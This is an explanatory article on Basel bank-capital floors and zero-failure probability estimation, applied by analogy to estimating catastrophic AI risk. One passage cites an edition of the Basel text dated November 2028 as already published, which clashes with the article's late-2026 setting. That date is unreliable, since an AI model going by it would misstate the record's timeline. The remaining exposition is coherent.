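# Conservative floors and the aggregation of probability estimates for catastrophic AI risk

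## How bank rules set minimum default and loss estimates

A conservative floor is a fixed minimum for a risk estimate that applies even when the data suggest a lower number. Banking supervisors have used floors for about two decades because lenders that estimate their own risks often work from short records, in which a rare loss may never appear. Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause or help cause harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society. No such event has happened, so estimates of this risk have even less evidence behind them. They come from surveys of researchers, forecasting panels, and tests of AI models that analysts connect to real-world harm through a chain of assumptions. The estimates differ widely, so anyone who wants a single figure has to decide how to combine them and whether to set a minimum for the result.

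Floors address the problem of low-default portfolios, which is what bankers call groups of loans with too few recorded defaults for anyone to estimate the default rate reliably. For example, a bank might have 1,000 highly rated corporate borrowers, none of which defaulted last year. Dividing defaults by borrowers gives an estimated default rate of zero. Yet if each borrower had a one in 2,000 chance of default, independently of the others, the bank would still see no defaults in about 61% of years. Real defaults cluster in recessions, which makes years without defaults even more common and bad years worse.

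With their supervisor's permission, large banks may use their own risk estimates in the formula that sets their minimum capital, which is the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses before depositors lose money. If a bank estimated a loan's risk as zero, the formula would require no capital for that loan.

### Default, loss and exposure

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, writes the international standards for these calculations, and national authorities turn them into binding rules. The Committee calls the use of a bank's own estimates the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach.

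Probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower fails to meet its obligations within one year. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach* chapter on minimum requirements defines a borrower as in default when the bank considers it unlikely to pay in full without the bank seizing collateral, or when it is more than 90 days late on a material obligation. The chapter lists signs that a borrower is unlikely to pay, including a bankruptcy filing and a distressed restructuring that forgives or postpones part of the debt.

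Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the amount owed that the lender loses if the borrower defaults. The Committee means economic loss, so the bank has to count the cost of collecting the debt and the cost of waiting for the money as well as the sum missing from its accounts. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount owed at that moment. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss:

Expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

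A €10 million loan with a 1% probability of default (PD) and a 40% loss given default (LGD) has an expected loss of €40,000 a year. In a typical year most such loans lose nothing and a few lose millions, so the average shows up only across many similar loans.

Banks therefore sort borrowers into grades, at least seven for those that have not defaulted, and estimate one PD for each grade. They start with the average share of borrowers in the grade that defaulted within a year. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires at least one source of data that goes back five years or more and includes a mix of good and bad years. A bank may use its own experience, pool data with other banks, or match its grades to those of a rating agency and use the agency's default rates. Five years is a short record for the safest grades. If a grade holds 100 borrowers and the true PD is one in 2,000, the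 bank should expect to wait 20 years for one default.

### Margins, input floors and output floors

The rules correct for thin data in more than one place, and the corrections behave differently.

A margin of conservatism is an amount added to an estimate, and it grows with the estimate's uncertainty. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires banks to add one to their estimates of probability of default, loss given default and exposure at default "to avoid over-optimism". The bank must relate the margin to the likely range of errors and make it larger where methods and data are less satisfactory. It must also be more cautious when it has less information about a borrower it is assigning to a grade, which is the step before estimation. The general rule leaves the size of the margin in each case to the bank and its supervisor.

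An input floor is a minimum value that an estimate must take before it enters the risk calculation. It takes no account of how much data the bank has. The two corrections combine in a simple way:

PD used = the larger of (estimate + margin) and the floor

Suppose a bank estimates a PD of 0.02% and adds a margin of 0.02 percentage points, for a total of 0.04%. If the floor is 0.05%, the bank must use 0.05%. If the bank were less sure of its data and added 0.04 points instead, it would use 0.06%, and the floor would have no effect. The floor is thus a backstop for cases in which the margin is too small. It does not correct an estimate that is too low but still above the minimum, such as an estimate of 0.5% when the true risk is 2%.

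Floors also discard information. If a bank estimates PDs of 0.01% and 0.04% for two borrowers, the formula uses 0.05% for both, although the bank may have good reasons to think one is safer. But a supervisor can easily check that a bank has applied a floor. A margin mostly preserves the ranking of borrowers, but the bank has to judge its own uncertainty, and a bank that is overconfident about its estimates may well underestimate their error too.

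An output floor limits the result of the calculation. Regulators express a bank's risk as risk-weighted assets, in which each loan counts for more or less than its face value depending on its riskiness. The capital requirement is a percentage of the total. Banks without permission to use their own models apply a standard method with weights fixed by the regulator. Under Basel III's output floor, a bank that uses its own models must count at least 72.5% of the total that the standard method would give. If its models produce risk-weighted assets of €60 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank must count €72.5 billion. Unlike an input floor, an output floor guards against errors from any source, including the formula itself, but it does not show which estimate was wrong. It also requires a trusted standard method for comparison.

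### The figures and the reasons for them

Basel II set the PD floor at 0.03% in 2004, which is one default per 3,333 borrowers a year. Basel III raised the floor for corporate and bank exposures to 0.05%, or one in 2,000, as set out in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach* chapter on risk components. Loans to sovereign governments are exempt, as is any part of another loan that a sovereign guarantees. The exemption is hard to defend on statistical grounds alone, because government defaults are rare and there is little data on them, which are reasons to set a floor elsewhere.

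For LGD the minimum depends on what the bank can seize. These floors apply to corporate loans for which the bank uses its own LGD estimate:

| Type of corporate loan | LGD floor |
|---|---|
| Unsecured | 25% |
| Secured by financial collateral | 0% |
| Secured by receivables (money that customers owe the borrower) | 10% |
| Secured by commercial or residential property | 10% |
| Secured by other physical collateral | 15% |

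The floors for secured loans apply in full only when the collateral covers the whole loan after a haircut, a deduction for the chance that it sells for less than its stated value. Otherwise the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision prescribes a weighted average of the secured and unsecured floors. If a bank lends €10 million against a building worth €10 million, the 40% haircut on property means the building counts for €6 million. The floor is then 10% on the €6 million that is covered and 25% on the other €4 million, which averages 16% for the whole loan.

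Some banks are allowed to estimate PD but not LGD. The Committee sets their LGD at 40% for an ordinary unsecured corporate loan, 45% for one to a bank or other financial institution, and 75% for subordinated debt, which ranks behind other creditors' claims. Banks that do estimate LGD face a second minimum besides the one in the table, and this one changes with their data. Their estimate may not be lower than the long-run average loss across all the defaults in their data, and it must allow for a downturn, when collateral sells badly. For money already lent, EAD must be at least the amount by which the bank's capital would fall if it wrote the loan off completely, plus any provisions and write-offs it has already made.

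When the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published the final Basel III reforms in December 2017, it described the input floors as a way to ensure a minimum level of conservatism in the models' parameters. It presented the whole package as a response to excessive variation in risk-weighted assets, since banks' models had produced very different capital requirements for similar loans. Banks also have a motive to prefer lower estimates, which reduce the capital they must hold, and the Committee expressly forbids them to choose among their own rating systems to minimise the requirement.

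None of this yields a particular number. The paragraph that imposes the 0.05% floor gives no derivation for it and cites no default study, confidence level or assumed length of record. A floor derived from a record with no defaults would have to be higher for a bank with 50 borrowers than for one with 5,000, but the Basel floor is the same for both. It is best read as a convention that supervisors could agree on, so anyone who used the figure in another field would be adopting that convention without the negotiations that produced it.

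### One loan through the capital formula

A floor of 0.05% looks trivial. Its effect becomes clear only when a loan goes through the formula that turns PD into capital.

The formula treats each borrower's fortunes as a mixture of two influences, the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and circumstances of the borrower's own. A correlation, R, sets the weight of the shared part. The calculation then assumes a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse, and works out the share D of borrowers with a given PD that would default in it:

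D = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

Capital = EAD × LGD × (D − PD)

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below a given value. G is its inverse, which turns a probability back into a value. Subtracting PD at the end removes the expected loss, which banks are meant to cover through provisions. This version omits the adjustment for the loan's maturity. It also fixes R at 24%. The full rule lowers R for riskier companies, but R is still almost 24% for very safe borrowers.

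For example, a bank might estimate a PD of 0.01% and an LGD of 15% for an unsecured corporate loan of €10 million. G(0.0001) is about −3.719. The economic shock adds √0.24 × 3.090, or 1.514, for a sum of −2.205. Dividing by √0.76 gives −2.529, and 0.57% of the normal distribution lies below that value. The formula therefore predicts that 0.57% of such borrowers default in a one-in-a-thousand year, 57 times the ordinary rate.

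With the floor of 0.05%, G(PD) becomes −3.291, the sum −1.777 and the quotient −2.038. The default rate in the bad year is now about 2.1%.

| PD used | LGD used | Default rate in the bad year | Expected loss | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (bank's estimate) | 15% (bank's estimate) | 0.57% | €150 | €8,400 |
| 0.03% (Basel II floor) | 15% | 1.39% | €450 | €20,400 |
| 0.05% (Basel III floor) | 15% | 2.08% | €750 | €30,400 |
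| 0.05% (Basel III floor) | 25% (floor, unsecured) | 2.08% | €1,250 | €50,700 |

The PD floor multiplies the expected loss by five but the capital by only about 3.6, because the default rate in the bad year rises less than in proportion to PD. The LGD floor raises LGD from 15% to 25%, which increases both expected loss and capital by two thirds because both are proportional to LGD. Together the floors make the capital six times as large. If the borrower had pledged the €10 million building, the LGD floor would be 16%, and the capital about €32,400.

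The simplification somewhat overstates the effect of the PD floor. In the full formula, the maturity adjustment is larger for safer borrowers, which closes part of the gap before any floor applies. For a loan of two and a half years, the PD floor would raise capital by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 3.6.

When PD is exactly zero, G(PD) is minus infinity, so D and the capital are both zero whatever the correlation or severity. This is the strongest technical argument for a minimum PD above zero, but it does not show how high the minimum should be.

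Even after both input floors, the capital is only half a percent of the loan. The standard method is much stricter. It gives a company with the highest external ratings a risk weight of 20%, which at the basic 8% requirement means €160,000 of capital on this loan. The output floor is 72.5% of that, or €116,000. This comparison is only indicative, because the output floor applies to the bank's total, not to single loans. But if all of a bank's loans were like this one, the output floor would still raise its required capital after the input floors had been applied.

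### Where the floors stand in late 2026

The floor values have been stable, but their adoption has been much less uniform. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach* text on risk components has the same PD and corporate LGD floors in the edition with an effective date of January 2022 as in the edition dated November 2028, which incorporates a technical amendment on hedging counterparty credit risk.

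In the European Union, most of the framework has applied since 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026), a comparison of the three main jurisdictions by an accounting and consulting firm. EU law phases in the output floor, which reaches the full 72.5% in 2030. The Bank of England issued the United Kingdom's final rules in January 2026, with a general start date of 1 January 2027. Both jurisdictions keep the output floor and internal models for credit risk. A floor can evidently greatly change the capital required for one very safe loan but barely change the total for a banking system. According to the same comparison, the British regulator expects the whole package to raise the main capital requirements of major banks by less than 1% in aggregate by 2030, and plans to offset increases elsewhere.

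On 19 March 2026, US banking agencies proposed a different system, the "expanded risk-based approach". *Bulletin 2026-9* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, explains for community banks that the approach would apply to the country's largest and most international banks (Categories I and II) and that smaller banks could opt in. The proposal would end the use of internal models for credit risk. Banks under it would no longer supply their own PD estimates, so there would be no need to set a floor on them.

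The proposal would also drop the 72.5% output floor. The largest American banks now calculate two sets of capital ratios, one with the standard method and one with their own models, and the proposal would replace both with a single calculation. Dropping the floor makes no difference for credit risk, because banks would no longer have a modelled result to compare with the standard one. It matters for market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets, where banks could still use internal models. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* describes this as a rejection of the international standard that may lead other jurisdictions to relax their own rules. It also notes that the proposal keeps models where frequent data allow robust calibration. Market prices are available every day, while defaults among safe corporate borrowers happen only once in decades.

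Regulators can also lower floors. *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the March package would cut the minimum risk weight for most securitisations (bundles of loans sold to investors in slices) from 20% to 15%, closer to the international standard. A 2023 American proposal to raise capital requirements significantly failed after opposition from Congress, the industry and some Federal Reserve governors. The levels of these minimums depend on politics as well as risk analysis.

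The American rules were not yet final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026).

### The AI counterparts

Each quantity in the bank calculation has a rough counterpart in the analysis of catastrophic AI risk.

| Bank rules | AI risk | What changes |
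|---|---|---|
| Probability of default within one year | Probability of a catastrophe within a stated period | Periods range from a year to the rest of the century, and definitions of the event vary |
| Loss given default, as a share of the amount owed | Severity, in lives, money or another stated unit | No contract limits the loss |
| Exposure at default, in money | Scale of exposure: the people, institutions and systems that the harm could reach | Exposure grows as AI spreads, and no ledger records it |
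| Expected loss | Expected harm: probability × severity, with severity scaled to the exposure | Most of it falls on people outside the company that built the system |

A bank floor and an AI estimate need to be converted to the same period before they can be compared. A minimum of 0.05% a year, applied every year for 75 years, gives a cumulative probability of about 3.7%. A forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe over the same 75 years implies about 0.14% a year if the risk is constant, though few people who study AI expect it to be.

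The analogy between default risk and AI risk is weakest where it relies on a portfolio of similar cases. A probability of default describes a grade of similar borrowers, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires that the borrowers in the data be comparable with those to which the bank applies the estimate. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and each new system differs from its predecessors in ways that matter for risk, so there is no large group of similar systems with a known failure rate. A probability of AI catastrophe is therefore a degree of belief about one course of events, and whether or not a catastrophe occurs, that single outcome can hardly show that the estimate was too high or too low.

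There are also almost no past events from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. A bank that has seen no defaults in its best grade can look at its weaker grades, other banks, or a rating agency's decades of data. Analysts of AI risk can look at lesser incidents and other technologies, but they have to argue that each is relevant. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also requires estimates to rest on historical experience and empirical evidence, and rules out those based purely on judgement. Many published probabilities of AI catastrophe are based purely on judgement, so a bank could not use them in its capital calculation, even with a floor.

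The closest precedent in the Basel texts is climate risk, another hazard for which the past is a poor guide. The Committee advises banks with material exposure to first include the risk directly in their estimates, then add a margin of conservatism where data are poor or scarce. It sets no special climate floor. This is some evidence that supervisors facing a new risk with little history chose the correction that varies with uncertainty. They could do so because banks already had ordinary credit estimates to add the margin to, and the general PD floor still applied.

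Finally, bank defaults and AI catastrophes differ in who bears the loss. When a bank's borrowers default, the capital requirement means that shareholders' money absorbs the losses first, and the loss on a loan cannot much exceed the amount owed plus the costs of recovery. Bank failures do harm outsiders, which is why supervisors intervene. But the victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be people with no stake in the developer and no say in its decisions, and the harm could exceed the value of everything the company owns. A higher risk estimate does not by itself create a reserve against that harm, though some writers have proposed capital rules for AI developers.

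A probability floor has a larger effect when the possible loss is this large. On the €10 million loan, the PD floor added €600 to the expected annual loss at the bank's own LGD. For an event that would kill a tenth of the world's eight billion people, the same 0.05% gives an expected toll of 400,000 deaths a year. If the floor is the only basis for the 0.05%, that entire figure comes from the choice of minimum.

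## What few or no recorded failures can show

A record without failures does limit how large a risk can be, but the limit is often higher than people expect. Suppose that each of n independent trials fails with the same probability p. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck, so an analyst can rule out every value of p for which that luck has a chance below 5%. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

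(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 borrower-years without a default (1,000 borrowers for one year, or 100 borrowers for ten), the bound is 0.3%, six times the Basel floor of 0.05%. A lender would need about 6,000 default-free borrower-years to lower the bound to the floor.

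The record is far shorter for an event that affects the whole world at once. Ten years without an AI catastrophe, counted as ten independent trials, would rule out only annual probabilities above 26%. Anyone who estimates a much lower annual risk is relying on something other than the record.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who summarise medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked before drawing conclusions from "zero events detected". Unlike a loan default, which a bank can hardly overlook, a side effect can go unrecorded for years if nobody tests for it.

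### From an upper bound to an estimate

The figure 3/n is the highest risk the record leaves plausible, rather than a best estimate. Drug regulators nevertheless use it to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in trials. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A reaction seen in none of 1,000 trial patients gets a figure of 0.3%, while one seen in a single patient has an observed rate of 0.1%.

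A Bayesian analyst gets a best estimate by starting with a prior distribution, which weights each possible value of p before the data come in, and updating it to a posterior distribution. For trials that either fail or succeed, analysts often use the beta family of priors because the update is simple addition. A Beta(a, b) prior carries as much information as a failures and b successes in earlier trials, and n more successes turn it into Beta(a, b + n). The best estimate of the chance that the next trial fails is the posterior mean, a / (a + b + n).

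A uniform prior sets a and b to 1, which makes all values of p equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who want to assume little, sets both to one half.

| Method | Best estimate, 10 clean trials | 95% limit, 10 clean trials | Best estimate, 1,000 clean trials | 95% limit, 1,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency and upper bound | 0% | 26% | 0% | 0.30% |
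| Uniform prior | 8.3% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys prior | 4.5% | 17% | 0.05% | 0.19% |

The Jeffreys estimate for 1,000 clean trials equals the Basel floor, apparently by coincidence.

Priors meant to add no information have little effect when the record contains many failures, but a large effect when it contains none. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that as the beta parameters a and b shrink together towards zero, so do the estimate and the 95% limit, although each of these priors is meant to be neutral. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior among the neutral ones. Winkler, Smith and Fryback object to them all, because each puts half its weight on failure rates above 50%, which nobody believes about a medical product or a highly rated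 borrower.

Winkler and colleagues propose using existing knowledge instead. In their main example, a dye that radiologists have long injected into patients causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of cases, and a new dye has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the known rate for the old one. Winkler and colleagues choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 clean cases, the best estimate is 0.022% and the 95% limit is 0.11%. This answer is much more useful, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the new dye resembles the old one. If the new dye worked differently, the same calculation would make us far too confident that serious reactions were rare.

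A cautious input can even make the final answer less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate, which the rule of three puts at no more than 3 in 13,000. If the disorder affects one newborn in 250,000 and the test catches 99.9% of cases, that upper limit gives just under a 2% chance that she had it. Winkler and his co-authors' best estimate of the false-positive rate, one in 14,000, gives 5.3%. The cautious figure made the illness look about a third as likely, so a parent or doctor relying on it might have worried too little. Winkler and his co-authors conclude that analysts should be "candid" about the whole distribution and apply caution only when making the decision.

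A floor is similar to a prior that gives no weight to values below the minimum. Unlike an ordinary prior, its effect doesn't weaken as data accumulate. After a million borrower-years without a default, a bank using the Jeffreys prior would estimate a PD of 0.00005%, but the capital formula would still use 0.05%.

### Borrowers in several grades

A single grade may contain too few borrowers for a bank to learn much from that grade alone. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed a method they called "most prudent estimation", which assumes only that the bank has ranked its grades correctly. The method soon became common among banks.

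A bank might have 100 borrowers in grade A, its safest, 400 in B and 300 in C, with no defaults last year. Grade A cannot be riskier than B or C, so the worst case for A is that all three grades have the same PD. The zero-failure formula then applies to all 800 borrowers. For B, the worst case is that it is as risky as C, so the formula applies to the 700 borrowers in those two grades. Grade A is excluded because it may be safer than B, so the absence of defaults in A does not limit B's risk. For C, the formula applies only to that grade's 300 borrowers.

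| Grade | Borrowers used | Bound at 50% confidence | Bound at 90% | Bound at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.09% | 0.29% | 0.86% |
| B | 700 | 0.10% | 0.33% | 0.98% |
| C | 300 | 0.23% | 0.76% | 2.28% |

On its own, grade A would have a 90% bound of about 2.3%, so the ranking lowers its bound considerably. The data cannot confirm the ranking, because no grade has had a default. All the bounds in the table exceed the Basel floor of 0.05%, so the floor would not affect a bank that used any of them.

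The method becomes more conservative once there are a few defaults. If two borrowers in B and one in C default, A's 90% bound rises to 0.83%, although nobody in A defaulted. The bounds for B and C are 0.95% and 1.29%, so all three exceed the whole portfolio's default rate of 0.375%. Pluto and Tasche acknowledge that some practitioners may find this too conservative. They suggest scaling the three bounds down until their average matches the upper bound for the whole portfolio, which gives 0.65%, 0.74% and 1.01%. They warn that scaling them to the observed default rate would remove all the conservatism.

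Pluto and Tasche leave open which confidence level to use, although this choice affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. Going from 50% to 99.9% raises A's bound almost tenfold on the same data. They favour moderate levels and expect the choice to depend partly on expert judgement. In *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, Tasche (2011) tried to remove this choice. He proved that for independent defaults the upper bounds equal Bayesian limits under a prior slightly more pessimistic than the uniform one. For 1,000 borrowers and one default, the bound is 0.17% at 50% confidence, 0.27% at 75% and 0.47% at 95%. The posterior mean under a uniform prior is about 0.20% and requires no confidence level. Choosing the prior still takes judgement, but Tasche found that in practice his neutral and conservative priors give similar results.

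### When failures come together

All of this assumes that borrowers default independently. In the Basel model, defaults are independent only for a given state of the economy, a property called conditional independence. *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) explains this easily missed distinction for newcomers to Pluto and Tasche's method.

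Because defaults cluster in recessions, a year without any may show only that the economy was doing well. Suppose that 800 borrowers each have a probability of default (PD) of 0.86%. If they default independently, the chance of a year without any defaults is about one in 1,000. With a correlation of 12%, the lowest that the Basel formula uses for companies, the chance is one in ten. A year without defaults is therefore strong evidence against a PD of 0.86% if defaults are independent, but fairly weak evidence if their correlation is 12%.

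The 90% bounds in Pluto and Tasche's example rise accordingly, from 0.29% to 0.86% for A, from 0.33% to 0.96% for B and from 0.76% to 1.89% for C. At 99.9% confidence, A's bound rises from 0.86% to 5.29%. If defaults were perfectly correlated, all 800 borrowers would default together or not at all, so the bank would have one trial instead of 800, and its 90% bound would be 90%. Repeated tests of one AI model have the same problem if the failures share a cause.

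Extra years of data lower the bounds much more than extra borrowers do, because each year brings a new state of the economy. Pluto and Tasche extend the example to five years without defaults and let the economy's condition carry over partly from one year to the next. A's 90% bound falls from 0.86% to 0.11%. With fully independent defaults, it would be about 0.06%. At 50% confidence, the bounds for A and B are both 0.03%, where the Basel floor would finally take effect.

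### A floor from simulation

Casellina, Landini and Uberti (2025) tried to supply the missing reason for the Basel floor of 0.05% in *A Rationale of the PD Floor Under the IRB Framework*. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervisors, published it in November 2025 as a staff paper, which does not represent EBA policy.

They start from the capital formula, which correctly predicts the default rate in a one-in-a-thousand bad year only if the bank knows the true PD. A bank only has an estimate, and when the estimate is too low, the predicted default rate is too low as well. Some banks will overestimate the PD, but on balance estimation error makes default rates exceed the prediction in more than 0.1% of years. Löffler, in *The Effects of Estimation Error on Measures of Portfolio Credit Risk*, had found the same kind of bias in simulations,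 where losses that a bank would consider 0.3% likely might really be 1% likely.

To correct for this, Casellina and her co-authors replace the estimated PD with something higher:

Corrected PD = average default rate + G(β) × standard error

As before, G turns a probability into a value on the bell curve. The standard error, which comes from the capital model itself, measures how much the average default rate would vary between banks with the same true PD. Its square is the chance that two given borrowers default in the same year minus the square of the PD, all divided by the number of years. The confidence level β sets the strength of the correction, which is zero at 50%, because G is zero there, and grows as β approaches 100%. The same authors had introduced this method in *Credit risk measures and the estimation error in the ASRF model* (2023), where they presented the fact that it needs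 no prior distribution as an advantage.

They find β by simulation. The computer generates thousands of banks with a known true PD. Each bank observes its borrowers for several years, then calculates its average default rate and the corrected prediction for a bad year. The computer then generates one more year and counts how many banks have a default rate above their prediction. Because bad years are rare, the program draws more of them than would normally occur and gives them less weight in the count. It searches for the β at which 0.1% of banks exceed their prediction.

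With 1,000 borrowers, 15 years of data and a correlation of 24%, the required β is about 79% for a PD of 1%, 83% for a PD of 0.5% and 87% for a PD of 0.25%. It keeps climbing as the PD falls, and at some point it runs out of room. With ten years of data, the lowest PD for which the correction works is 0.25%, and β is already 99.2%. At a PD of 0.05%, default rates exceed the corrected prediction 2% of the time, 20 times the target. Casellina and her co-authors propose to set the floor at the lowest PD that the method can still correct, and they calculate it for 40 combinations:

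| Correlation | Years of data | 250 borrowers | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 7 | 1.20% | 0.70% | 0.55% | 0.45% | 0.35% |
| 24% | 10 | 0.70% | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| 24% | 15 | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 24% | 20 | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.075% |
| 12% | 7 | 0.75% | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.175% |
| 12% | 10 | 0.45% | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
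| 12% | 15 | 0.30% | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 12% | 20 | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.04% |

Casellina and colleagues conclude that the Basel floor is adequate for at least 1,000 borrowers and more than 15 years of data, and that it therefore "appears as justified". Their own table gives this little support. For 1,000 borrowers and 15 years, the limit is 0.10% or 0.15%, two or three times the Basel figure. With 20 years it falls to 0.05%, but only at the lower correlation. That correlation is wrong for these borrowers, because the Basel formula assigns almost 24% to companies this safe. None of the table's 20 results at 24% is as low as 0.05%. A more natural reading of the table is that the Basel floor is too low for most of the banks it describes, at least by this method.

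However, the method estimates the PD by the plain default rate, so a bank with no recorded defaults gets an estimate of zero. The program also sets the standard error to zero, so no value of β can raise the estimate, and a single default in the following year counts as an excess. Such cases account for nearly all of the 2%. With a true PD of 0.05%, 1,000 borrowers and a correlation of 24%, about 79% of years have no defaults. About 10% of banks therefore see none in ten years, and about 21% of those have at least one in the next year, or about 2% of all banks. At a PD of 0.20%, the same calculation gives roughly 0.1%, which is the entire allowance, and the first workable value in the table is 0.25%.

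The limit in the paper is thus mainly the point at which clean records become too common. One remedy is a floor, and another is an estimator that gives a positive estimate after a clean record, such as Pluto and Tasche's bound or a Bayesian mean. Löffler reports that averaging over the unknown parameter values corrects the bias, but Casellina and her co-authors ruled out that option by choosing not to use priors. They also did not simulate banks that apply a floor, and left the calibration of floors to later work. They do show convincingly that a bank relying on raw default rates needs some minimum, and that the minimum should be higher when the bank has fewer borrowers, a shorter record or more strongly correlated defaults. AI risk presents all three difficulties, with a handful of developers, a few years of relevant history and systems built in similar ways. The table has no row for such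 a case, and extending it by guesswork would not give a usable number.

### Severity

A short record can mislead even more about the size of losses than about their frequency. A bank can manage this problem because it can hardly lose much more than the whole loan. For a portfolio in which every recorded default ended without a loss, Tasche suggests applying the zero-failure bound to the chance that a default causes any loss, and then assuming that the loss would be 100%. This gives an upper estimate of loss given default (LGD) that does not depend on how losses are distributed.

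A record of past losses can put an upper limit on the mean loss only if the largest possible loss is known. The sizes of some kinds of disaster roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−α) for a minimum loss of 1. The lower α is, the more common very large losses are. If α is 1.1, the mean loss is α / (α − 1), or 11. Losses above 1,000 contribute 11 × 1000^(−0.1), or about 5.5, which is half the mean. Only about one loss in 2,000 is that large, so the chance that a sample of 100 losses contains none of them is (1 − 0.0005)^100, or about 95%.

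An analyst with 100 recorded losses will therefore usually have no example of the events that account for half the expected harm. Across samples without such an event, losses average about 5.5 instead of 11. The analyst would need about 6,000 recorded losses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one above 1,000.

An alternative is to fit a curve to the smaller losses, but the estimated mean then depends heavily on the exponent α. With 100 losses, the usual estimate of α has a standard error of about 0.11, so a true value of 1.1 could easily be estimated as anything from 0.9 to 1.3. The mean is 4.3 if α is 1.3 and infinite if α is 1 or below. Real harm is limited by the number of people alive, but if the unit is one death, a cap at eight billion lowers the mean in this example by only about a tenth.

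A floor on probability does not correct this error. If an analyst raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.05% but takes the severity from a record that lacks the largest events, the estimate of expected harm can still be far too low. A floor on severity would need separate justification, and in the Pareto case the data provide very little.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The bounds above all depend on a model being right, whether it is the independence of trials, the Basel correlation or the shape of the Pareto tail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what happens to a very small calculated risk once the analyst admits that the calculation could be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A safety report gives the probability of X if A is true. The probability that people care about has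 two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Neither part can be negative, so the total is at least as large as the second part:

P(X) ≥ P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

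Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though a mistake can kill the patient. Ord and his co-authors distinguish errors of calculation, model and theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made an error of model. Their theory was right, but their model ignored a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating.

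Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk from the RHIC, an American collider, below two in a billion per year. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the planets and stars that astronomers can see. The analysis had about 30 steps, and with only a one in 10,000 chance of error in each, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They then used the date at which the Earth formed to close the gap, and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year. Their point about survival applies to any record without failures if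 a failure would have left nobody to record it.

Some physicists have given much smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study of how courts should treat such risks, the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^−40. Such a figure is a very poor guide to the actual risk, because the argument behind it could be flawed. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each one in a trillion, their product would be 10^−24, which is 10^16 times larger than 10^−40.

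Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated risk is close to zero, correcting almost any flaw in the calculation would raise the estimate, because there is almost no room below it. They say this reasoning doesn't forbid acts like dropping a pencil, which no one can prove is safe, because there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They accept that their own reasoning could be flawed, but even with only a 10% chance that they are right, the one in a billion in the example should rise to about one in ten million.

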